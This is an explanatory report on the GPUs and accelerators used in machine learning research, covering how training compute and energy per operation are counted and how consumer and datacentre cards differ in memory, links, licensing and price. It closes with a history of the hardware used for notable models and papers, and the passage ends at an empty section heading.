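# GPUs in machine learning research: from consumer cards to datacentre accelerators, and the energy they use

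## What a GPU does and how its energy use is counted

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw 3D images, mostly for games. By the mid-2000s Nvidia and ATI had begun adapting them for general computing, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts. Machine learning researchers later adopted GPUs because the arithmetic behind neural networks suits them well. The term accelerator now covers any chip that speeds up machine learning, including GPUs and rival designs such as Google's TPUs. Accelerators range from gaming cards to chips sold only for servers.

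Each generation of accelerator does more arithmetic for the same electricity. AI's total electricity use is still rising because companies install new chips faster than engineers can improve their efficiency, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing. Energy per operation and total energy use are different quantities that are easy to confuse.

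### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds a matrix, or grid of numbers, called its parameters. The layer multiplies its input by this matrix, a step called matrix multiplication.

Multiplying a matrix with N rows and P columns by one with P rows and M columns gives a matrix of N × M numbers. Each number is the sum of P products, one for each pair of matching entries in a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. That takes P multiplications and P − 1 additions, or roughly 2P operations, so the full multiplication takes about 2NPM operations. For two square matrices with 10,000 rows each, that is 2 trillion operations.

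Training roughly triples the count. The network first makes a prediction (the forward pass). The training software then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size for every layer, one to find the change to that layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the layer before it. The count therefore rises from 2NPM to 6NPM, where P × M is the number of parameters in the layer and N is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² operations.

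The rule leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the others. Attention is also matrix multiplication, but in a large model it needs as much arithmetic as everything else only when the model processes around 64,000 tokens at once. The remaining steps involve so little arithmetic that the textbook ignores them.

Operations other than matrix arithmetic still take time. *Data Movement Is All You Need*, a 2020 study of one layer of the language model BERT, found that matrix-type operations made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61.0% of the running time. Much of the remaining time was spent moving data. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share far higher for today's large language models, with matrix programs accounting for "the vast majority" of both time and energy.

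### Why a GPU does it faster than a CPU

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs an ordinary computer. Because it must run an operating system and many applications and handle attached devices, its designers give much of the chip's area to large caches (fast on-chip memory), circuits that guess which instruction comes next, and control logic. *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* (Davis, 2025) describes how groups of GPU cores instead share a single instruction unit, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. Matrix multiplication can use all of that arithmetic capacity because each number in the result can be computed independently, so thousands of cores can work at once.

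Many slow cores also do more work for the same power than a few fast ones. A core that runs four times as fast draws about sixteen times the power, so a designer can replace one fast core with sixteen cores at a quarter of the speed and get about four times the work (16 × ¼) for the same power.

Since 2017 Nvidia has also added Tensor Cores, which do only matrix arithmetic. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. The first Tensor Core did 64 of these pairs per tick, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Each Tensor Core in the H100, Nvidia's main server chip of 2022, does 512.

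A GPU's measured speed advantage over a CPU depends heavily on the test. Davis timed a 2017 Nvidia server chip, the V100, against a 48-core Intel server on matrices with 10,000 rows, using the best available software library for each, and the GPU was about five times as fast. This probably understates the advantage, because the GPU library was still speeding up at the largest size Davis tried, and the test used 64-bit numbers, which the V100's Tensor Cores could not handle. The gap is much larger at the 16-bit precision common in AI. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives over 300 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, against 2 trillion for a strong server CPU. The difference in power is small next to the difference in speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of 2025 models, the top Nvidia chip has 2.2 to 3.1 times the rated power of top server CPUs.

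### Operations and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Dividing the FLOP in a job by a chip's speed in FLOP/s gives the time the job takes. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that speed a job of a trillion FLOP takes about a thousandth of a second. This peak is 528 Tensor Cores times 1,024 FLOP per core per tick times 1.83 billion ticks per second (see the reference page *peak FLOPS*).

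Real jobs run below a GPU's peak speed, and the fraction of the peak they reach is called utilisation. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the practical ceiling for an H100 at around 80–85%. A 2023 Epoch AI study gave a range of 20% to 70% for whole training runs.

A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which sets how many bits store each number. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with some bits holding the digits and others the position of the point. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 gives up some digits to cover a wider range of sizes. FP8 uses 8 bits, and FP4 uses 4, which can represent only sixteen values. Fewer bits mean less precision and less data to move, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia added FP16 circuits to its chips in 2016, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024, so an old chip's FP32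 speed is not directly comparable with a new chip's FP4 speed.

Manufacturers' tables can also mislead by listing speeds that apply only under certain conditions. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, with an asterisk because this speed requires sparsity, meaning that at least two in every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, the 989 trillion given above.

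### Power, energy and what the building adds

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on an electricity bill, is the energy that a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses 16.8 kWh a day. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

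The 700 watts is the chip's rated power, which manufacturers list as thermal design power (TDP). Strictly, TDP is the amount of heat that the chip's cooling must be able to remove. All the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat, so people use TDP as a rough estimate of the chip's maximum power draw. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, a processor's peak power draw can be higher than its TDP, and its average is usually lower.

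A GPU's power limit is a reasonable estimate of its actual power draw during heavy matrix work. Liu and colleagues report that matrix programs routinely push Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, to its limit of about 1,000 watts. The chip's built-in software then slows the clock to stay within the limit, so a program that uses less energy can run faster. One of their programs needed 0.6% more clock cycles than Nvidia's best version but used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.19% faster.

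For other work, rated power can give very inaccurate energy estimates. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured training and inference jobs (inference means running a finished model) on A100 chips. Some jobs that took the same time to within 10% differed by a factor of up to 6.6 in energy per chip. Multiplying hours by TDP would have given nearly the same energy estimate for each of them.

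Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers; cooling and losses in the electrical equipment push it higher. PUE does not give the accelerators' share, because the computers also contain CPUs, memory and network equipment. For example, a hypothetical datacentre that draws 1.3 megawatts, of which 1.0 goes to computers and 0.6 to the accelerators inside them, has a PUE of 1.3, but its accelerators get only 46% of the power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share in real AI datacentres at about 40%.

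### Energy per operation

Watts are joules per second, and speed is operations per second. Divide one by the other and the seconds cancel:

energy per operation (joules) = power (watts) ÷ speed (FLOP/s)

Dividing the H100's 700 watts by its 989 trillion FP16 operations per second gives about 0.7 trillionths of a joule, or 0.7 picojoules (pJ), per operation. The inverse is energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule or, equivalently, FLOP/s per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt, which matches this calculation.

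The answer varies greatly with the number format. The figures below use Nvidia's speeds, halved where Nvidia assumes sparsity, and a power of 700 watts throughout. TF32 is an Nvidia format that keeps 19 bits of a 32-bit number.

| Arithmetic on an H100 | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 10.4 pJ |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 495 | 1.4 pJ |
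| FP16 or BF16, Tensor Cores | 989 | 0.7 pJ |
| FP8, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 0.35 pJ |

These figures are best cases, because they divide power by a speed that real jobs do not reach. An H100 that draws full power at 50% utilisation uses 1.4 pJ for each useful FP16 operation. The figures also cover the whole chip, including the energy used to fetch numbers from memory. Karfakis and colleagues count only the arithmetic, and their FP16 figure for the A100 is coincidentally also 0.70 pJ. Reading one byte from the A100's main memory takes about 105 pJ, 150 times as much as one operation, so the A100 as a whole uses considerably more than 0.70 pJ per operation.

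### Four quantities that can move in different directions

Energy per operation is the energy a chip uses to perform one calculation. Power is the rate at which a chip, or a building full of them, draws electricity. Energy per training run is the total used to produce one trained model, which depends on the number of operations and the energy each one uses. Total electricity demand covers all training runs, all use of finished models and everything else the machines do.

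A hypothetical example shows how these measures can move in different directions. A laboratory replaces its old chips with new ones that are four times as fast and draw twice the power. It uses them to train a model that needs ten times as many operations, and it halves the number of runs per year.

| | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 200 | 800 |
| Power per chip | 400 W | 800 W |
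| Energy per operation | 2 pJ | 1 pJ |
| Operations per run | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Energy per run | 10,000 kWh | 50,000 kWh |
| Runs per year | 20 | 10 |
| Total per year | 200,000 kWh | 500,000 kWh |

Energy per operation has halved, and every other measure of energy or power has gone up. Repeating the old run on the new chips would have used 5,000 kWh, half as much as before, but the laboratory chose to train a bigger model.

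Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model took around 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's 0.7 pJ per operation, that comes to about 20 million kWh. This is a lower bound because it assumes FP16 at peak speed and leaves out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building. In total, the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak.

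How much the fall in energy per operation matters therefore depends on what hardware machine learning research runs on, why newer chips are more efficient, and whether the growing scale of training cancels the gain.

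## What separates a consumer card from a datacentre accelerator

Nvidia sells GPUs in three classes. Consumer cards, mostly sold as GeForce, go into gaming PCs. Workstation cards, such as the RTX A6000, go into professional desktops and small servers. Datacentre accelerators, such as the H100, go into large servers. All three run Nvidia's CUDA software, so a researcher can train the same neural network on any of them with enough memory. Other companies sell similar ranges, but Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 80% of desktop GPU sales and over 90% of datacentre GPU sales.

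### Memory, links, cooling and price

A GPU keeps the model it is running in memory chips outside the processor. Consumer cards use GDDR memory, which sits around the processor. The top datacentre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside the processor and has a much wider connection to it. HBM is faster and more expensive. The RTX 5090, the top consumer card, has 32 GB of GDDR, which it can read at 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia's newest datacentre chip, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM. A company blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), gives its speed as 19.2 TB/s, down from the 22 TB/s that Nvidia first announced.

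Workstation cards mostly use GDDR memory, as consumer cards do, but have more of it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has the same processor as the RTX 5090 and 96 GB of memory, according to *Blackwell*, Chips and Cheese's analysis of the design.

Consumer and datacentre GPUs differ even more in the links between chips. Every GPU card plugs into PCIe, the general-purpose slot on a computer's main board. The RTX 4090, the top consumer card of 2022, can send about 32 GB per second each way through it. Datacentre accelerators also have NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, which carries 450 GB per second each way on the H100. Nvidia left NVLink off the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

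Datacentre and workstation cards also have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can find and repair a bit that flips by accident. Most gaming cards lack it or have it switched off. A flipped bit might spoil one pixel for one frame in a game, but it can corrupt a parameter in a training run, and the chance of this grows with the number of cards and the length of the run.

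Gaming cards carry their own fans and are bulky. The RTX 5090 is 304 mm long, fills two slots and draws up to 575 watts, according to TechPowerUp. Four of them would need up to 2,300 watts, not counting the rest of the computer. That is well beyond the 1,600-watt power supply, the largest ordinary size, that George (2020) recommended in *Literature Review and Implementation Overview* for a machine with four older gaming cards. Workstation cards draw less power, often 300 watts, and usually have a "blower" fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the case, so several can sit side by side. Small Chinese AI companies have bought RTX 5090s refitted with blowers, according to TechPowerUp's *Possible Specs of NVIDIA GeForce "Blackwell" GPU Lineup Leaked*. Many datacentre cards have no fan and rely on the server's airflow. The main version of the H100 is a module that bolts onto the server's board,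 rather than a card.

Datacentre chips have long cost many times more than consumer cards. In January 2018 the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 and Nvidia's V100 server chip over $9,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). Part of that premium paid for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations and which the V100 did about 20 times as fast as the gaming card. Neural networks do not need 64-bit precision, and the difference in 64-bit speed between the two classes has since faded. The B300, Nvidia's top datacentre chip of 2025, has so few 64-bit units that Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their 64-bit trend for the top chips.

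### The licence clause

Nvidia also separates the classes by contract. Around New Year 2018 it changed the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers, the software that a card needs to reach full speed. The new licence barred datacentre use except for blockchain processing. The Register found that a copy dated 31 December 2017 did not include this restriction.

Nvidia said it had never designed these cards to run around the clock in tightly packed racks. A technician at an academic medical research facility objected that much research does not need the precision of the server cards, and that the clause left researchers open to legal threats. Nvidia replied that it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses below "data center scale". A spokesperson described a datacentre as a larger deployment, often in racks of several servers, that gives many users access to always-on GPUs.

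The current driver licence, dated 25 February 2025, is stricter on paper. Under clause 2.8, users may run GeForce and Titan software only on GeForce or Titan cards they own, and not in datacentres. The licence no longer includes the blockchain exception, and it neither defines a datacentre nor exempts research. Another clause lets an academic institution give its students and staff access to the software, but it does not lift the datacentre ban.

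A university lab with a few GeForce machines is therefore relying on Nvidia's 2018 assurance to a news site, but a university that fills a machine room with GeForce servers for hundreds of users fits Nvidia's description of a datacentre. George, who built a cluster at Regis University in Denver where six consumer GPUs served dozens of students and staff, read the licence as allowing small academic use. For larger clusters, he advised buying server-grade cards "or risk being sued". Nvidia told The Register that it would work with users case by case. The ban on datacentre use does not cover workstation cards, which gives universities a reason to buy them even when a gaming card could do the same calculations.

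### The same generation side by side

A fair comparison of consumer and datacentre GPUs depends on the number format. When a chip adds up the products in a matrix multiplication, it can store the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Nvidia's specifications for the RTX 4090 list 330 trillion FP16 operations per second with a 16-bit total and 165 trillion with a 32-bit total. Training normally needs the 32-bit total, because a small product added to a large 16-bit number can be lost to rounding. Nvidia quotes BF16 speeds for gaming cards only with a 32-bit total, so BF16 is the better format for comparing training hardware.

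The table pairs the top consumer card with a top datacentre accelerator from the same year. All speeds exclude speedups from sparsity, and the consumer cards' FP8 speeds assume that running totals are kept in 16-bit precision.

| | RTX 4090 (2022) | H100 (2022) | RTX 5090 (2025) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 165 | 989 | 210 | 2,250 |
| FP8 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 661 | 1,979 | 838 | 4,500 |
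| Rated power | 450 W | 700 W | 575 W | 1,100 W |
| BF16 trillion FLOP/s per watt | 0.37 | 1.41 | 0.36 | 2.05 |
| FP8 trillion FLOP/s per watt | 1.47 | 2.83 | 1.46 | 4.09 |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 80 GB HBM3 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM3e |
| Memory speed | 1.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price | $1,599 | about $30,000 | $1,999 | about $50,000 |

The gaming cards' prices are launch prices from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* and TechPowerUp. Nvidia publishes no list prices for the H100 or B300. The H100 figure is a typical reseller's price. The B300 figure is rougher and is based on Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate that the chip costs almost five times as much as a top server CPU, which lists for roughly $10,000.

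In BF16 the H100 does six times as much arithmetic per second as the RTX 4090 for 1.6 times the power, so it is nearly four times as efficient. By 2025 datacentre chips were five to six times as efficient as consumer cards, because they had improved by 45% over the previous generation while consumer cards had not improved. The datacentre advantage is smaller in FP8, at about two times in 2022 and almost three in 2025.

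The consumer card is faster at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the Tensor Cores. The RTX 4090 reaches 83 trillion FLOP/s against the H100's 67 trillion and draws 250 watts less, so it is almost twice as efficient. This matters for graphics, some simulations and any program that is not mainly matrix multiplication.

Until recently, consumer cards were also clearly cheaper for the compute they provide. At launch the RTX 4090 cost about $10 per trillion BF16 FLOP/s, against about $30 for the H100. An RTX 5090 at its list price also costs about $10, and a B300 about $22. But few people can now buy an RTX 5090 at its list price. In November 2026 the cheapest at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price the card costs about $31 per trillion BF16 FLOP/s, more than the B300. It is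 still cheaper in FP8, at about $8 per trillion FLOP/s against $11 for the B300, and the B300 also needs a server that costs far more than a gaming PC.

The shortage affects cheaper cards too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price in ten countries, found that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. Rubin does not yet have a gaming counterpart that might relieve the pressure on prices, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* reports only a rumour of one for 2027.

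### Products that blur the classes

Nvidia often sells one processor design in consumer, workstation and datacentre cards. For example, it used the chip from the RTX 4090 in the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, and the L40, a datacentre card. Both have a 300-watt power limit, and the L40 has 48 GB of error-correcting GDDR memory and no fan. A card's class therefore depends on the whole product and its intended buyers rather than on the processor alone.

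This report counts the L40 and its relatives, such as the T4 of 2018 and the A40 of 2020, as datacentre accelerators, as do Del Sozzo and colleagues. These cards have no HBM and are slow at 64-bit arithmetic. Each processing block in the A40's gaming chip has 2 cores for 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 32 in the A100's chip. On paper, the L40 reaches 0.60 trillion BF16 FLOP/s per watt, 1.6 times the figure for the RTX 4090. The real gap is probably smaller, because the listed speed assumes a clock rate that a 300-watt card may not hold during heavy matrix work.

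Titan cards are hard to classify. Nvidia sold them to the public, and its licence groups them with GeForce as consumer cards. But the Titan V of 2017 had the same processor as the V100 and used HBM, so its hardware puts it with the datacentre chips. A count that sorts cards by memory type alone would therefore include it among datacentre cards.

Workstation cards often end up in university servers. For example, George's price comparison set a $7,845 machine with four GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards against a $22,615 "server-grade" one, but the server's four GPUs were Quadro RTX 5000s, which are workstation cards. They cost about twice as much as the gaming cards, and most of the remaining difference came from other parts, such as $3,675 of server-class drives. Installing a workstation card in a server doesn't change what kind of card it is, but a study that divides hardware only into "consumer"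 and "server" may count it as either.

Google's TPUs have no retail price to compare, because shops don't sell them as cards. Researchers mostly rent them by the hour through Google's cloud. Epoch AI gets around this in its hardware database by counting a GPU or TPU as machine learning hardware if someone has used it to train a notable model or if a major cloud company rents it out for that purpose. TPUs belong with the datacentre accelerators because they have HBM and dedicated links between chips, and they run only in datacentres.

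### How much memory training takes

Memory was the first thing to push large training runs off consumer cards. Training software has to store more than the parameters themselves. With Adam, the most common method for updating parameters, it keeps four numbers for each one:

- the parameter
- its gradient, which shows how the parameter should change
- a running average of past gradients
- a running average of their squares

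At full precision (FP32) each number takes 4 bytes, so training needs 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB of memory.

Doing the multiplications in BF16 does not usually reduce the memory needed per parameter. The software typically keeps 2-byte copies of the parameter and its gradient for the fast arithmetic, plus 4-byte versions of the parameter and both averages, because tiny updates would be rounded away in 16 bits. The total is still 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes.

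The 112 GB figure also doesn't include the activations, the intermediate results that the software saves during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Their size depends on how much text the model processes at once. The software can discard some of them and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes more time and energy.

| Card | Memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | Cards needed for 7 billion parameters |
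|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 2 billion | 4 |
| RTX A6000 or L40 | 48 GB | 3 billion | 3 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion | 2 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | 6 billion | 2 |
| B300 or Rubin | 288 GB | 18 billion | 1 |

These are best cases, since activations need memory too. A model of 1.5 billion parameters would fill an RTX 4090, leaving no memory for them. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 56 B300s or 667 RTX 4090s.

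### Why splitting a model makes links matter

The simplest way to use several cards is to give each a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text. This speeds up training but does not help when the model is too big for one card. The software then has to divide the model itself. It can give each card some of the layers, with each card passing its results to the next, or it can split every matrix so that each card computes part of every multiplication and the cards combine their parts at every layer. Either way, data that would have stayed in one card's memory has to move between cards throughout the run.

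An RTX 4090 can read the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter BF16 model from its own memory in 0.014 seconds, but sending them to another card over PCIe takes about 0.44 seconds. In that time the card could have done 72 trillion BF16 operations at peak speed. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train the model on about 1,700 tokens. An H100 could send the same 14 GB over NVLink in 0.03 seconds. Careful software overlaps sending with computing and sends as little as it can, so cards do not stand idle for the whole transfer. But the less time the arithmetic takes, the less of the transfer can overlap with it, and a card still draws power while it waits.

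Nvidia doubled the PCIe speed with the RTX 5090, which cuts the transfer to about 0.22 seconds. Over the same period NVLink's lead over PCIe grew, with Rubin reaching about 1.5 TB/s each way, based on Nexithon Technologies' figure of 3.0 TB/s in total.

Ostrovsky estimated that a recent frontier model took 10²⁶ operations to train. To finish in 100 days at half of peak BF16 speed, a company would need about 23,000 H100s drawing 16 megawatts, or about 140,000 RTX 4090s drawing 63 megawatts. Assuming 50% for both overstates the performance of the RTX 4090s, because six times as many chips would have to stay in step over much slower links.

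### What consumer cards still do well

Many research projects stay well within these limits. A model with a few hundred million parameters fits on a single gaming card with plenty of room for activations, so the lack of NVLink does not matter. Students can learn on such models, and researchers can use them to test a new idea cheaply before trying it at scale.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can also fit on a 24 GB card. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the software freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 takes 14 GB and needs no gradients or averages. If the added set is 1% as large, it needs 70 million × 16 bytes, or about 1.1 GB. The total is about 15 GB, whereas full training of the same model would need five 24 GB cards.

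Running a finished model takes less memory still, especially after quantisation, which stores the parameters in fewer bits with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits each, 50 billion parameters take 25 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090. The card can also compute directly in FP4, which the RTX 4090 cannot. To write each token for a single user, the card has to read nearly all of the parameters once, so its memory speed of 1.8 TB/s limits it to about 70 tokens a second. That is enough for a chatbot with one user. A company serving thousands of people at once would process their requests together, which takes memory for every user's conversation as well as the model, and this again favours the cards with 288 GB.

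## Which hardware machine learning research has used since 2012

Nobody keeps a register of the chips used in machine learning research, so the history has to come from three partial sources: the hardware used for well-known models, the chips named in papers, and surveys of the hardware researchers can access. Large companies now produce most well-known models, while universities produce most papers, so these sources can give different results for the same year.

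### Landmark models

Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, and two co-authors trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. Training took five to six days. Each card had 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split the network between the cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers.

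| Year | Model | Developer | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 2 GTX 580s |
| 2014 | VGG (images) | University of Oxford | 4 Titan Blacks |
| 2016 | Neural translation system | Google | 96 K80s |
| 2017 | The first transformer | Google | 8 P100s |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | about 10,000 V100s |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 6,144 TPU v4s |
| 2023 | Llama, largest version | Meta | 2,048 A100s |
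| 2024 | Llama 3.1, largest version | Meta | over 16,000 H100s |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | racks of 72 Blackwell chips, total unpublished |

The Oxford group trained each of its networks for two to three weeks on four Titan Blacks, which were still cards that anyone could buy. Server cards came into use with Nvidia's K40 (2013) and K80 (2014). The K80 put two chips of the K40's generation on one board. In 2017 Google's researchers still needed only one machine, with eight P100s, to train the larger version of the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training took three and a half days, and a well-funded university lab could have bought the machine. Three years later OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in a Microsoft cluster, and Google researchers afterwards estimated that the training used 10,000 V100s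 for about two weeks.

The last two rows are less certain than the others. xAI said it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster for Grok 4, which does not mean that every chip worked on the model from start to finish. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Google has meanwhile stayed on its own chips and trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 TPUs. A few developers mix suppliers. Amazon trained Nova Pro on its own Trainium chips together with Nvidia's, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. (Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing open models.)

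The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on about 8,000 times as many chips as AlexNet. The peak speed of one chip rose about 600-fold, from 1.6 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 on a GTX 580 to 989 trillion in FP16 on an H100, partly because FP16 numbers are shorter. The increase in the number of chips therefore contributed more to the growth in computing power than the increase in chip speed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly reports that larger training clusters have likely been the biggest driver of growth in frontier training compute since 2018, ahead of longer training and better hardware.

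A list like this one favours the largest projects. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the emissions of machine learning models, covered hardware ranging from a single GTX 1080 gaming card to 1,024 TPU v3s. A wider sample is needed to see how common each class of chip was.

### Shares among notable models

Epoch AI keeps a running total of notable models by training chip. By August 2025 the total was 342, and the most used chips were the A100 (85 models), the V100 (68) and Google's TPU v3 (44). Subtracting each year-end total from the next gives the number of new models per year. The last column below is the share trained on the six datacentre chips that Epoch AI lists by name.

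| Year | Models | P100 or V100 | A100 | H100 | TPU v3 or v4 | Other | Named datacentre chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | 47 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 2% |
| 2018 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 56% |
| 2019 | 27 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 89% |
| 2020 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 86% |
| 2021 | 54 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 96% |
| 2022 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 92% |
| 2023 | 67 | 10 | 34 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 81% |
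| 2024 | 39 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 87% |
| 2025, to August | 14 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 57% |

"Other" covers all remaining hardware, including gaming cards, K40s and K80s, and chips released after the H100, so the last column is a minimum. It is almost uninformative for the years before 2018, because the 46 "other" models from that period include both GeForce and server cards. The dip in 2025 is based on 14 models, and newer datacentre chips are a much more likely explanation than a return to gaming cards.

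The middle rows are more useful because they show the most models that could have used consumer cards. From 2019 to 2022, only 13 of 159 models (8%) used anything outside the six named chips. Even if all 13 ran on gaming cards, consumer hardware had almost disappeared from this group within two years of the V100's first appearance in January 2018. Users were also reacting that month to Nvidia's ban on GeForce cards in datacentres. The ban may have contributed to the decline, but it can't explain the move to TPUs, which a third of the models used from 2019 to 2022.

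Counts of published models trail the hardware that laboratories are running by a year or more. The A100 went on sale in 2020, and the first notable model trained on it dates from April 2021. The H100 came out in 2022 and first appears in November 2023. By then, Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia had already sold more H100s than A100s.

The bigger weakness is that the list includes little ordinary research. Epoch AI aims to include models that were state of the art at release, or that have over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or similar historical importance, and it describes the list as non-exhaustive. The count also covers only models whose developers disclosed the chip, and its fall from 67 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 probably reflects growing secrecy more than a shortage of important models.

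### Chips that authors name in their papers

The Compute Index, run by Air Street Press and the search company Zeta Alpha, counts the AI papers that mention each accelerator. In 2024 Nvidia's chips appeared in 44,389 papers, 91% of all those that named an accelerator, according to Air Street Press's *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*. Google's TPUs came second with 1,702 papers, followed by Apple's chips (604), those of six startups together (586) and AMD's (264). The A100 was the most cited single chip, mentions of the H100 were growing quickly, and the V100 was still widely cited seven years after its release.

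TPUs appeared in under 4% of these papers in 2024, but two older TPU generations alone trained 15% of that year's notable models. Few people outside Google use TPUs, and Google produces many notable models.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4* (June 2025) projected the first fall in six years in the number of papers naming an accelerator. From counts up to 1 June, it forecast 43,300 such papers in 2025, down 11%, including 38,735 naming an Nvidia chip, down 13%. Nvidia's share had fallen from a peak of 94% in 2023 to nearly 90%. Air Street Press attributed most of the drop to timing, since work begun on H100s in late 2024 would not be published until late 2025. It also suspected that large laboratories were publishing less, and that more authors were using shared clouds or other companies' models over the internet and so often didn't know or didn't state the chip.

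Several things make these raw counts a poor guide to what people use:

- The number of papers keeps changing. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026. The server also covers physics and mathematics, but a rise in the number of papers naming a GPU could easily reflect more papers and no change in hardware.
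- Air Street Press searched for particular chips. Its Nvidia count for 2024 covered the 2080, 3090, 4090, K80, P100, V100, A100, H100, Titan and Jetson (a small computer for robots). Workstation cards such as the RTX A6000 are missing, and so is the GTX 1080 Ti, so the index cannot show how much work moved from gaming to workstation cards.
- Most authors leave the hardware out, or leave out some of it.

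In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how often papers report their hardware. They collected 6,517 papers on foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama) from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Their text gives the share that named a GPU type as both 16.8% and 24.2%, so the true figure is around a fifth. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The first authors could give the number of GPUs for 288 of these papers. Two researchers who read the papers found the number in 172, and the software used on the full collection found it in 116. Automated counts therefore miss many papers that do report their hardware.

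Published GPU counts also tend to be too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with the number the author reported. In 46% of these papers the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% fewer. Authors explained that they had left out GPUs used for experiments that weren't in the paper, or had described only the setup that ran the largest share of the work.

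### The typical paper's hardware, 2020 to 2025

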